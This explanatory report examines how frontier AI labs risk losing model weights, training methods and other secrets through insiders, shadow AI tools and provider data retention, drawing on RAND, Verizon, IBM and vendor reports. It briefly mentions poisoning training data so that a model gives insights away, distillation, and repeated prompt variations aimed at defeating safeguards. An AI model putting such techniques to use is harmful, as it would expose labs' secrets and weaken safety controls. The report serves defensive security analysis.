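# How AI Labs Can Lose Model Weights and Secrets Through Insiders and Unapproved Tools, and How Well the Proposed Controls Work

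## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Most sell access to a model without handing over the model itself. A customer sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. The business depends on secrets, including the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, the methods and code that produced it, the keys to the company's systems, and what its staff have learned about the model's dangers and weak points. Hackers may break in and steal these secrets. People who already have access can also leak them, on purpose or by accident, and so can the software those people use at work.

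The fullest public studies of the problem come from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the theft of trained models, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the same scheme to know-how.

### What a thief gains from each secret

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND singled them out because they gather everything expensive about a model into one file: the computing power (compute), the data and the methods. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only two more things to run the model. The first is compute for inference, the running of a finished model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand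 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The second is the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, which is a much smaller secret and which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. These models are old now, but weights are still worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than making one.

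The lab also cannot supervise a stolen copy, and nobody can recall the weights once copies have spread. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international bodies, points out that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company.

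Algorithmic insights are techniques and know-how that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they apply. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data, some improve a model after its main training, and others make the finished model run faster or answer better. A stolen insight improves every later model the thief builds, though it doesn't provide a working model, so the RAND team considers some insights more valuable than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. A rival that obtained this method before publication could have applied it to each new language model it trained.

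That gain depends on who the thief is. A training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though they might sell it to someone who has them. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little at small scale and much more in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, one design saves the equivalent of 10% of the compute in a small run and makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The likely buyers of stolen insights are therefore states and large competitors, while stolen weights would be useful to a much wider range of people and groups.

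Source code contains insights in working form. A training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a thief who copies it avoids the engineering needed to turn an idea into working code. Code also shows an intruder how the lab's systems fit together. Credentials (passwords, access keys and the tokens by which one program identifies itself to another) are useful mainly because they let a thief log in as an employee or a service and widen that access step by step. They are also the only secrets on this list that a lab can cancel after a leak.

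Labs also have to protect unpublished safety and security findings. These include prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, results of tests for dangerous abilities, and unrepaired flaws in the lab's own systems. An attacker can use such findings as instructions until the lab fixes the fault. Findings can also contain commercial secrets. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

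### Why algorithmic insights have gained in importance

Researchers measure the value of better methods in effective compute. If a new technique halves the computing needed to reach a given score, adopting it is equivalent to doubling a lab's chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a yearly gain of 2 to the power of 12/8, or about 2.8, which they round to three. Training compute at the frontier also grew about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year.

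A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimates a larger gain from better methods, about sixfold a year. It puts many tests of AI ability on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Suppose a competitor with a fixed stock of chips is two years behind in methods and steals all the methods it lacks. The theft would be equivalent to having nine times as many chips at the older rate, and thirty-six times as many at the newer one.

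Neither figure is firm. A December 2025 LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of between 16 and 60 each year. A commenter objected that a few models drove the result, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so that any later model matching them would look very efficient. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests much slower progress. Patel and Han paired published model designs with published text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the pairings. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model design improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold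 a year. Their models were tiny by commercial standards and used only public recipes, so the result is weak evidence of the pace inside a lab. It does suggest that methods for choosing and filtering data deserve as much protection as the design of the network, although Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models.

The labs' statements support the view that methods have become the larger part of their advantage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his evidence comes mainly from one company. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.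 He also compared three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the lab rewards a model for good results.

Methods also matter to a country that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests while using about a tenth of the compute, partly because of better algorithms. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The case shows how much a developer can save with good methods, however it gets them,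 but it is not evidence of theft.

An insight's value doesn't predict how hard the insight is to steal. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop remarked that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away in a conversation at a party. Insights can stay valuable for years, or lose their value within weeks because other people discover them independently.

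### Insiders and the tools they use

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with legitimate access to a lab's systems or information. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

A malicious insider takes secrets deliberately, for money, over a grievance, or for a cause. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that access to a lab's internal AI models increases the damage such a person can do. It also judges that the weights of a model in internal use are probably no easier to steal than those of a model sold to the public, and possibly harder.

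A careless insider means no harm. An engineer explains too much over dinner, a researcher leaves a revealing chart in a conference talk, or someone puts a file in a folder that outsiders can open. Background checks and the threat of prosecution do little to prevent this, because the person does not think they are disclosing anything.

A coerced or recruited insider acts for somebody else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion, seduction and candidate placement, in which an outside organisation gets its own person hired, as methods. Such an insider may have only a modest employee account but be backed by the planning and money of an intelligence service.

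A departing insider may copy files before leaving, or may take nothing but what they remember. A lab can close their account on the last day, but it cannot recover what they know. That hardly matters for weights, which nobody can memorise, but it matters a great deal for insights, and the RAND team added former employees to its list of threats when it turned from weights to insights. These categories of insider overlap. An engineer about to join a competitor might copy a directory on purpose, or might forget that old notes are still on a laptop at home.

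Shadow tools are programs and online services that staff use for work without their employer's approval; when the service is an AI system, the usual term is shadow AI. These tools give staff another way to leak secrets through carelessness. For example, an engineer with a bug in some training code might paste the code into a chatbot through a personal account. The text then goes to another company's servers and stays in the engineer's chat history, under terms that the lab never agreed to. The lab may have no record of what was sent, has no contract under which to demand its deletion, and may compete with the provider. An insight can leak this way because it may fit in a few lines, whereas a file of weights is far too large to paste into a chat window.

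Approved tools can also expose secrets. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's work to an employee on another team who has no permission to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading labs already describe this as a growing concern.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the resources behind them. Each class includes the abilities of those below it and has a matching weight security level (WSL) and insight security level (ISL).

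| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | Matching levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; experienced hackers trying targets at random | One person with some skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | WSL1, ISL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | WSL2, ISL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has far less but starts with access | Up to $1 million | WSL3, ISL3 |
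| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | WSL4, ISL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | WSL5, ISL5 |

RAND's assurances weaken towards the higher levels. A system at level 1 "can likely thwart" amateurs. A level 4 system can likely stop most standard operations by leading states, but one could only "plausibly" claim that a level 5 system stops most of their top-priority operations.

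Each insight level (ISL) includes the weight level (WSL) of the same number and adds measures to protect know-how. A lab may still aim for different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that wants WSL4 for its weights, because it expects attackers to target them, but only ISL2 for its insights. ISL1 and ISL2 amount to good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets and a programme against insider threats, while ISL4 and ISL5 can mean isolated buildings and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave labs to decide which insights deserve which level.

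Behind the levels stands a catalogue of attack vectors, RAND's term for individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to a secret. A real operation would chain several together. The 2024 study has 38 for weights and the 2026 study 44 for insights, each in nine categories. Six of the 44 are new:

- risks from former employees
- elicitation, the art of drawing a secret out of someone in conversation
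- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- shoulder surfing, or reading another person's screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of these depend on watching, listening or talking, which would rarely yield a file of weights. Unlike the earlier list, the later one also includes leaks through autocomplete and coding assistants.

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, OC3, because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although it notes in a footnote that the measures needed overlap only in part. This keeps the scale simple, but a single number can hide an uneven defence. A lab might have excellent protection against intrusion and little against a senior researcher who is already logged in. RAND's scores for how feasible each technique is have the same limitation, since each describes whichever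 member of the class is best at the technique without showing whether that is a gang or an employee.

Two of the four kinds of insider do not fit the scheme well. A careless employee has no operation, budget or plan to classify. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with the resources of OC4 or OC5, so a lab that meets level 3 has no assurance against that person.

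### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. In early December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that described theft from the two companies as still a hypothetical danger. Two people familiar with the matter had told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below RAND's level 3, which Faisal describes as enough to keep out crime syndicates and other groups without state backing. RAND's definition of level 3 also includes protection against insiders, which Faisal's description omits.

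RAND counted at least one leading model, perhaps two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. This is consistent with the later finding of no confirmed theft, because weights can leak without anyone breaking into the developer's systems.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND's 2024 list of threats to weights includes distillation, so whether anyone has "stolen" a leading model depends partly on whether distillation counts as theft.

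The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. Records of leaked insights are bound to be even less complete, since a researcher who tells a friend at another company about a training method leaves no log entry.

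## What company data show about staff sending secrets to AI tools

When an employee sends company data to a chatbot from a work computer, it often leaves a log entry. Many large employers run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans files, clipboards and network traffic for sensitive data and logs or blocks its transfer. Some also monitor activity inside the web browser. Security companies pool these records from their customers and publish the totals about once a year. The figures cover ordinary businesses, and no publisher reports on AI labs separately.

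### Verizon's counts of users and alerts

The best-known numbers come from the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon. Nearly a hundred organisations contribute to it, including police forces, insurers and security vendors. It centres on more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Over 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party.

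The figures on AI tools come from monitoring software on company devices, not from that collection. Verizon calls this non-incident data, which has larger samples but fewer contributors. Nobody has confirmed that any particular upload in this data did harm.

Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It counted anyone who opened an AI platform at least once every 15 days as a regular user. The figure includes both approved and unapproved tools ("authorized or not", in Verizon's words), so it covers engineers who use an assistant their company pays for. Many outlets nevertheless call all of these employees shadow AI users. The mistake probably began with Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced that employee use of unapproved "shadow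 AI" had tripled to 45%.

The kind of account people use is a better guide to shadow AI. Verizon reports that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% the year before. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) applies the 67% to all employees, which is almost certainly wrong. IT Brew's *Verizon’s DBIR sees more ‘self-inflicted’ GenAI troubles* (2025) described the earlier 72% as a share of the 15% of employees who were using AI, and Verizon treats the 67% as the same measure a year later. In *Findings from the 2026 Verizon DBIR that should shape your defenses*, Decarne also treats it as a share of regular AI users. He writes for Mimecast, a security company that contributes data to Verizon's study.

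On that reading, about 30% of all employees (67% of 45%) regularly used AI at work through an account their employer did not manage, compared with about 11% (72% of 15%) the year before. If the 15% and the 45% measure the same thing, which there is some reason to doubt, personal accounts became slightly less common among AI users but almost three times as common in the whole workforce.

To examine what people sent, Verizon also analysed 858,440 DLP events in which data was bound for generative AI tools that the employer did not trust. Shadow AI was the third most common kind of non-malicious insider action in the DLP records, and its share had risen fourfold in a year. If the AI events are a subset of the 4,280,149 non-malicious events, they make up about a fifth of them. Palo Alto Networks' *GenAI's Impact* (2025) reports a broadly similar share among that company's customers. In early 2025,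 generative AI accounted for 14% of data security incidents in their traffic to online business software, after the monthly number had grown 2.5-fold.

Source code was by far the most common type of data, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Code was reportedly in 28% of the events, though Verizon's text doesn't include a percentage for it. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2%, or about 27,500 events if every event counted equally. However, Verizon often weights its records so that each contributing organisation counts the same.

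Source code leads partly because of who uses these tools. In LayerX's *Enterprise GenAI Security Report 2025* (2025), which draws on browser monitoring software used by the company's customers, 39% of regular AI tool users worked in research and development. Programmers may be no more careless than their colleagues in finance and just have more occasions to paste something.

Verizon classed 766 confirmed breaches as privilege misuse, meaning that someone abused access they legitimately had. Where the motive was known, it was convenience in 60% of cases. Verizon gives the example of an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. LayerX later cited the 60% as a finding about "malicious insider breaches", but Verizon says the people in its example had no specific malicious intent. Someone who pastes code into a personal chatbot account to finish a job has much the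 same motive.

### How independent the other figures are

Several vendors have published numbers close to Verizon's, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A February 2025 LayerX report found that 14.5% of enterprise users accessed AI tools weekly and that 71.6% of requests to those tools came from non-corporate accounts. LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025*, published that October, put the two figures at 45% and 67%. Verizon's corresponding figures were 15% and 72% in its 2025 edition and 45% and 67% in its 2026 edition.

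LayerX is on Verizon's list of contributors, so the two companies may have published the same measurements. This is an inference from the matching numbers, because Verizon does not name the source of its AI usage data. Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*, however, appears to credit the 67% to Keep Aware, another browser security company on the list. LayerX presents the match as support from "independent data", but it would not be independent support if LayerX's own customers supplied Verizon's figures.

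The possible overlap also casts doubt on the jump from 15% to 45%. LayerX's February figure was for weekly use, while its October figure was for employees who "actively use" AI tools over an unstated period. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, has since bought LayerX, and its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) breaks down newer LayerX data by period. About 18% of users wrote prompts to AI tools weekly, 30% monthly and 41% quarterly, and the share reached 48% only over a longer span.

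Anyone who meets Verizon's threshold of use once every 15 days is also a monthly user, so the share of such people in Akamai's data cannot be much above 30%. Weekly use rose by about a quarter, from 14.5% to 18.2%. Part of the gap could arise because Akamai counted people who wrote prompts, whereas Verizon counted people who accessed a platform, and the mix of customers may also have changed between reports. Still, a threefold rise in one year looks doubtful, and some of it may come from comparing a weekly count with a longer-term one.

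LayerX's figures on pasting have been distorted more in retelling. In October the company reported that 77% of employees paste data into AI tools. Only 45% of employees used such tools at all, so 77% cannot be a share of all employees. As a share of AI users, it would be about 35% of the workforce. In February, LayerX had reported that 18% of enterprise users pasted data and under 1% uploaded files; by October the figure for uploads was 25%. Changes that large within eight months suggest that the company changed the denominator.

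OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, then misreported the finding as 77% of employees pasting sensitive company data. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated. Underhill's *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* (2025) gave the 77% figure in the headline and the February figure of 18% in the text. LayerX had reported in October that 22% of those who pasted had pasted personal or payment-card data. If the 77% refers to AI users, the people who pasted such data make up about 8% of all employees. Neither kind of data includes source code or research, so the result has little bearing on trade secrets.

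Estimates of personal-account use differ mainly because the publishers count different things. Netskope, which sells cloud security, reported in 2026 that 47% of users were on personal accounts. Akamai's figure is also 47%, but it is a share of conversations, not users.

| Publisher | What it counted | Share on personal or non-corporate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| LayerX, February 2025 | Requests to AI tools | 71.6% |
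| LayerX, October 2025 | AI usage | 67% |
| Verizon, 2026 | AI users on corporate devices | 67% |
| Netskope, 2026 | AI users | 47% |
| Akamai, 2026 | AI conversations | 47.1% |

The fall from 67% to 47% between the LayerX and Akamai figures may partly reflect different counting methods. Someone who uses a company account all week and asks one question from a personal account might count as a personal-account user, but that question would barely affect a count of conversations. Employers have also bought more licences in the meantime, which would lower the figure too.

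A work email address doesn't guarantee that the employer controls the account. A chart from Akamai shows that 14.4% of conversations under corporate identities ran on personal subscriptions, though Akamai's text gives the figure as a share of all enterprise conversations. If the chart is right, these conversations add 7.6 percentage points to the share of all conversations outside company licences, bringing it to about 55%. This matters because personal and business subscriptions can have different terms on what the provider may do with the text.

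These shares vary widely by product. More than 60% of conversations with ChatGPT, the standard version of Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek ran through personal identities. Akamai found that 98% of conversations with Gemini Enterprise, and 91% with the Copilot that Microsoft sells with its office software, ran through corporate identities. Vendors design those two products for company accounts, so the contrast doesn't prove that buying them moves staff away from personal accounts. Still, an average across all tools is a poor guide to a company that has settled on one of them.

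Less familiar tools are harder for an employer to track. Akamai found that the four most popular AI applications each reached more than 20% of an organisation's users on average, while those ranked below tenth each reached less than 5%. Browser extensions are also hard to monitor. Verizon found that at the average company more than 15% of users had installed an unauthorised AI extension. Many of these extensions read whatever page is open to give the AI context, so an employee can expose an internal document just by viewing it. Akamai counted AI extensions of all kinds and found that the share of users with one ranged from 9.5% at companies with more than 2,500 employees to 17.7% at those with 1,000 to 2,500.

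The share of this material that counts as sensitive depends on how each company defines the term. Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data, classed 39.7% of the data that staff put into AI tools as sensitive in 2026. LayerX found that 40% of uploaded files contained personal or payment-card data. The similarity is something of a coincidence, because LayerX's figure covers only files and two regulated types of information. In February LayerX had found that about half of all pastes contained something it classed as corporate information, a category that could include anything from a meeting agenda to an unreleased product design. Akamai warns about data exposure but gives no rate for sensitive content in conversations.

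### IBM's study of breached companies

IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach* study examined organisations that had already suffered a breach. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations for the study. The organisations came from 17 industries and 16 countries and regions. The breaches occurred between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Unlike counts of DLP alerts, this design can link a breach to its cost and circumstances.

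The study's main result on shadow AI is a rise from 20% to 43% in one year, but news outlets disagree about what the percentages measure. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI. Callahan, in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, describes it as a share of all security breaches. IBM's own article on the findings, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), omits the number, so it does not resolve the disagreement. "Security incidents" is the safer wording because a company can have a security incident without any data reaching an outsider.

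On either reading, the 43% applies only to IBM's sample, which includes only companies that had a breach. If 50 out of 1,000 companies suffered a breach in a year, and shadow AI played some part in 43% of those cases, it would affect about 22 companies, or roughly 2% of the total. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue similarly warns that ransomware's presence in 48% of breaches does not mean that any given company has a 48% chance of an attack.

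A breach that "involved" shadow AI was not necessarily caused by it. Where many employees have personal chatbot accounts, investigators will find those accounts after all sorts of breaches, including ones that began with an unpatched server. Companies may also be vague about which tools are unapproved. Emerging Europe reports that 68% of the organisations had no AI governance policy in place (35% had none at all and 33% were still writing one). Without a policy, staff have no clear way to know which tools are allowed, and the person answering Ponemon's questions has to decide afterwards which ones count as shadow AI.

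The trend has only two data points because IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first in the series to study shadow AI. Some of the increase since then may come from companies learning to look for it.

Two other numbers from the same study are easy to confuse with the 43%, and neither measures how often employees send data to a chatbot. IBM (2026) announced that more than 20% of organisations had reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. It also announced that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general.

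### Gaps in the monitoring data

An alert shows only that software recognised a pattern. The flagged code may be a company's most valuable algorithm or a few lines that the employee copied from a public website. Verizon does not report how many of its 858,440 events the software blocked, or how many a human reviewer later judged harmful. None of these publishers has traced an upload to a competitor that gained from it. The data therefore measure exposure, and how much of it leads to loss depends on what the provider keeps and who can later read it.

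It is also hard to tell from alert counts how many people were involved. In LayerX's February report, employees who pasted data into AI tools did so an average of 6.8 times a day, and 3.8 of those pastes contained company information. At that rate, one person would produce about 840 such events in a 220-day working year, and roughly a thousand people could account for all of Verizon's. The true number of people is surely larger, since DLP software doesn't catch every paste, but some people probably account for many more events than others. According to Verizon, contributors who supply DLP data have consistently found that a small group of employees commits a large share of policy violations. Akamai found a similar skew in ordinary use, with an average of 36 conversations per user and at least 144 for the top 5%.

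Verizon does not publish the number of employees or companies behind the events, so nobody can calculate the rate per employee needed to predict how many such uploads to expect at a company of a given size.

The companies in these datasets are not typical either, because they pay for monitoring. Some do so because they have a lot to protect and strict rules to enforce, and others because they have already had trouble. The first group may have fewer leaks than average and the second more, so it is hard to say which way this skews the results. The mix of companies can also change from year to year, and Verizon acknowledges that changes in its contributors influence its data.

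Monitoring can even lower the recorded count without reducing the exposure of secrets. Verizon's account figures cover corporate devices, so they omit an employee who photographs a screen with a personal phone and uploads the picture from that phone. Someone who knows that the security team monitors the company laptop has a reason to do this. On the laptop, ordinary typing is harder to assess than a file transfer. LayerX noted that practically all users type their prompts, yet its figures on shared data cover pastes and uploads.

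The alerts cover only data that the software can recognise. Card numbers have a fixed format and program code has a distinctive syntax, but a research idea that someone explains in their own words has neither. The 3.2% for research and technical documentation therefore probably omits much of the know-how that staff share in conversation with AI tools. LayerX says that even source code rarely triggers older keyword rules, and that monitoring inside the browser typically finds two to three times as much shadow AI as DLP does. It gives no data for the second claim, and it sells browser monitoring.

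Nearly every publisher here has a commercial interest in its results. Akamai, Netskope, Cyberhaven, Palo Alto Networks and IBM all sell products that address the problem they measure, and Verizon sells security services and relies on such vendors for much of its data. This interest is more likely to affect definitions, such as what counts as sensitive or whether a percentage refers to employees or to AI users, and the reports are least clear about these. It is no reason to think the underlying logs are false. Figures that work against the seller deserve somewhat more trust, such as Akamai's weekly figure of 18% for AI use, because Akamai would have gained from a more dramatic number.

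## Text, files and recordings given to outside AI services

If a researcher at an AI lab pastes two pages of notes on a new training method into another company's chatbot to tidy them up, the lab's monitoring records end when the text leaves the company. What happens to the notes after that depends on the provider's terms, the type of account and the settings the researcher chose.

The best-known real case is from 2023. According to UpGuard (2026), a security vendor that compiled ten such incidents, three semiconductor engineers at Samsung gave ChatGPT proprietary source code, chip yield data and a recording of an internal meeting within 20 days in March and April. The engineers wanted help with debugging and meeting notes. Samsung banned generative AI across the company within weeks, but it had lost control of the copies on OpenAI's servers. UpGuard also writes that the material became training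 data the moment the engineers sent it, but it offers no evidence, and training does not work that fast.

In January 2026 news outlets reported that the interim director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had uploaded at least four documents marked "For Official Use Only" to the public version of ChatGPT. In May 2026 an employee of CB Financial Services put customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers into an unapproved AI tool while preparing a presentation. UpGuard describes the bank's report as the first cybersecurity disclosure to the Securities and Exchange Commission to result from unauthorised AI use. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a lab would have less reason to disclose a similar leak of its training notes.

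### What the provider keeps

On a personal ChatGPT account, the researcher's notes stay in the chat history until the researcher deletes them. OpenAI may then take up to 30 days to erase its own copy, or longer for legal or security reasons, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If the researcher uploaded the notes as a file and ChatGPT saved it to the researcher's library, deleting the chat does not delete the file. A temporary chat does not appear in the history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

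Personal Claude accounts have the same 30-day limit after deletion, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for some data. If an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. If a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists the same periods for business customers' flagged text and feedback. An AI lab's notes on dangerous abilities, or on prompts that defeat safeguards, are more likely than most text to be flagged, so the provider could keep some of the lab's most sensitive material longest.

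Chats on a business account aren't necessarily deleted sooner. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* says that, by default, ChatGPT Business and Enterprise keep chats until the user deletes them, although the owner of an Enterprise account can set a time limit. Companies can also connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API). Both providers normally delete text sent this way within 30 days, but they keep some stored files and conversations for longer.

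### Training and staff review

Personal and business accounts differ more clearly on training. OpenAI may use personal chats to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, but by default it does not use business or API content. In 2025 Anthropic required people with personal accounts to choose whether to allow training (Anthropic, *Updates to our consumer terms*, 2025). If they agree, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years. Opting out later prevents future use, but the text remains in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

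Under these settings, data from personal ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions goes into model training only if the user allowed it. This contradicts Akamai's claim that data went into public model training when employees used a work email address with a personal subscription.

People may also read the notes. OpenAI says authorised staff and outside contractors may open personal chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models unless the user has opted out. It may also send parts of the content to contractors, who label it for use in training or safety work. These readers would have little interest in most companies' notes, but an AI lab's notes could be read by a competitor's employee whose job is to improve models.

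UpGuard describes how such review can expose more than users expect. Contractors who worked on Meta's AI models in 2024 and 2025 saw users' full names, phone numbers and home addresses, and one contractor found personal information in up to 70% of the chats they reviewed. Masking personal details would have protected those users, but it would do little to protect the researcher's notes, where the secret is the method.

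### Accounts with no data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI offers this to API customers that it approves, so an employee with an ordinary chat account does not have it. OpenAI's *Your data* also lists several gaps. OpenAI may keep stored conversations, uploaded files and searchable document collections even for a customer with ZDR. If a request calls another company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to the data it receives. Prompt caching, which saves a model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, can leave encrypted data derived from the prompt on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours.

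In 2026 the providers' safety monitoring conflicted with ZDR. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for ending ZDR on its most capable models from 9 June 2026. Anthropic now keeps text sent to the Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default. Its staff cannot normally read this text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

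In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. However, OpenAI's developer terms let it withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under one of the replacement arrangements, OpenAI may keep flagged text and have people read it.

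Anthropic has since developed a similar system. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported its public beta in November. It analyses conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read them. These systems reduce the data the provider holds, but they give the lab another archive of its own secrets to protect. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic also offers eligible customers ZDR with the Fable models for internal use, as a temporary measure.

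### The New York Times case

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and they wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang turned down a request for wholesale preservation after a conference in January 2025, but on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to erase.

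According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to personal accounts, ChatGPT Team (a paid plan for businesses) and API customers without ZDR, but not to Enterprise or Edu accounts or API customers with ZDR. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it was still storing some user data from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. If an American researcher had pasted notes into a personal account in June and deleted them the same day, a copy could still have been among that data.

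A separate order gave the publishers access to some chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a federal court upheld Wang's order for 20 million de-identified logs. OpenAI had drawn them at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. If the sample came from a pool of 20 billion, each log had about a one in a thousand chance of being selected.

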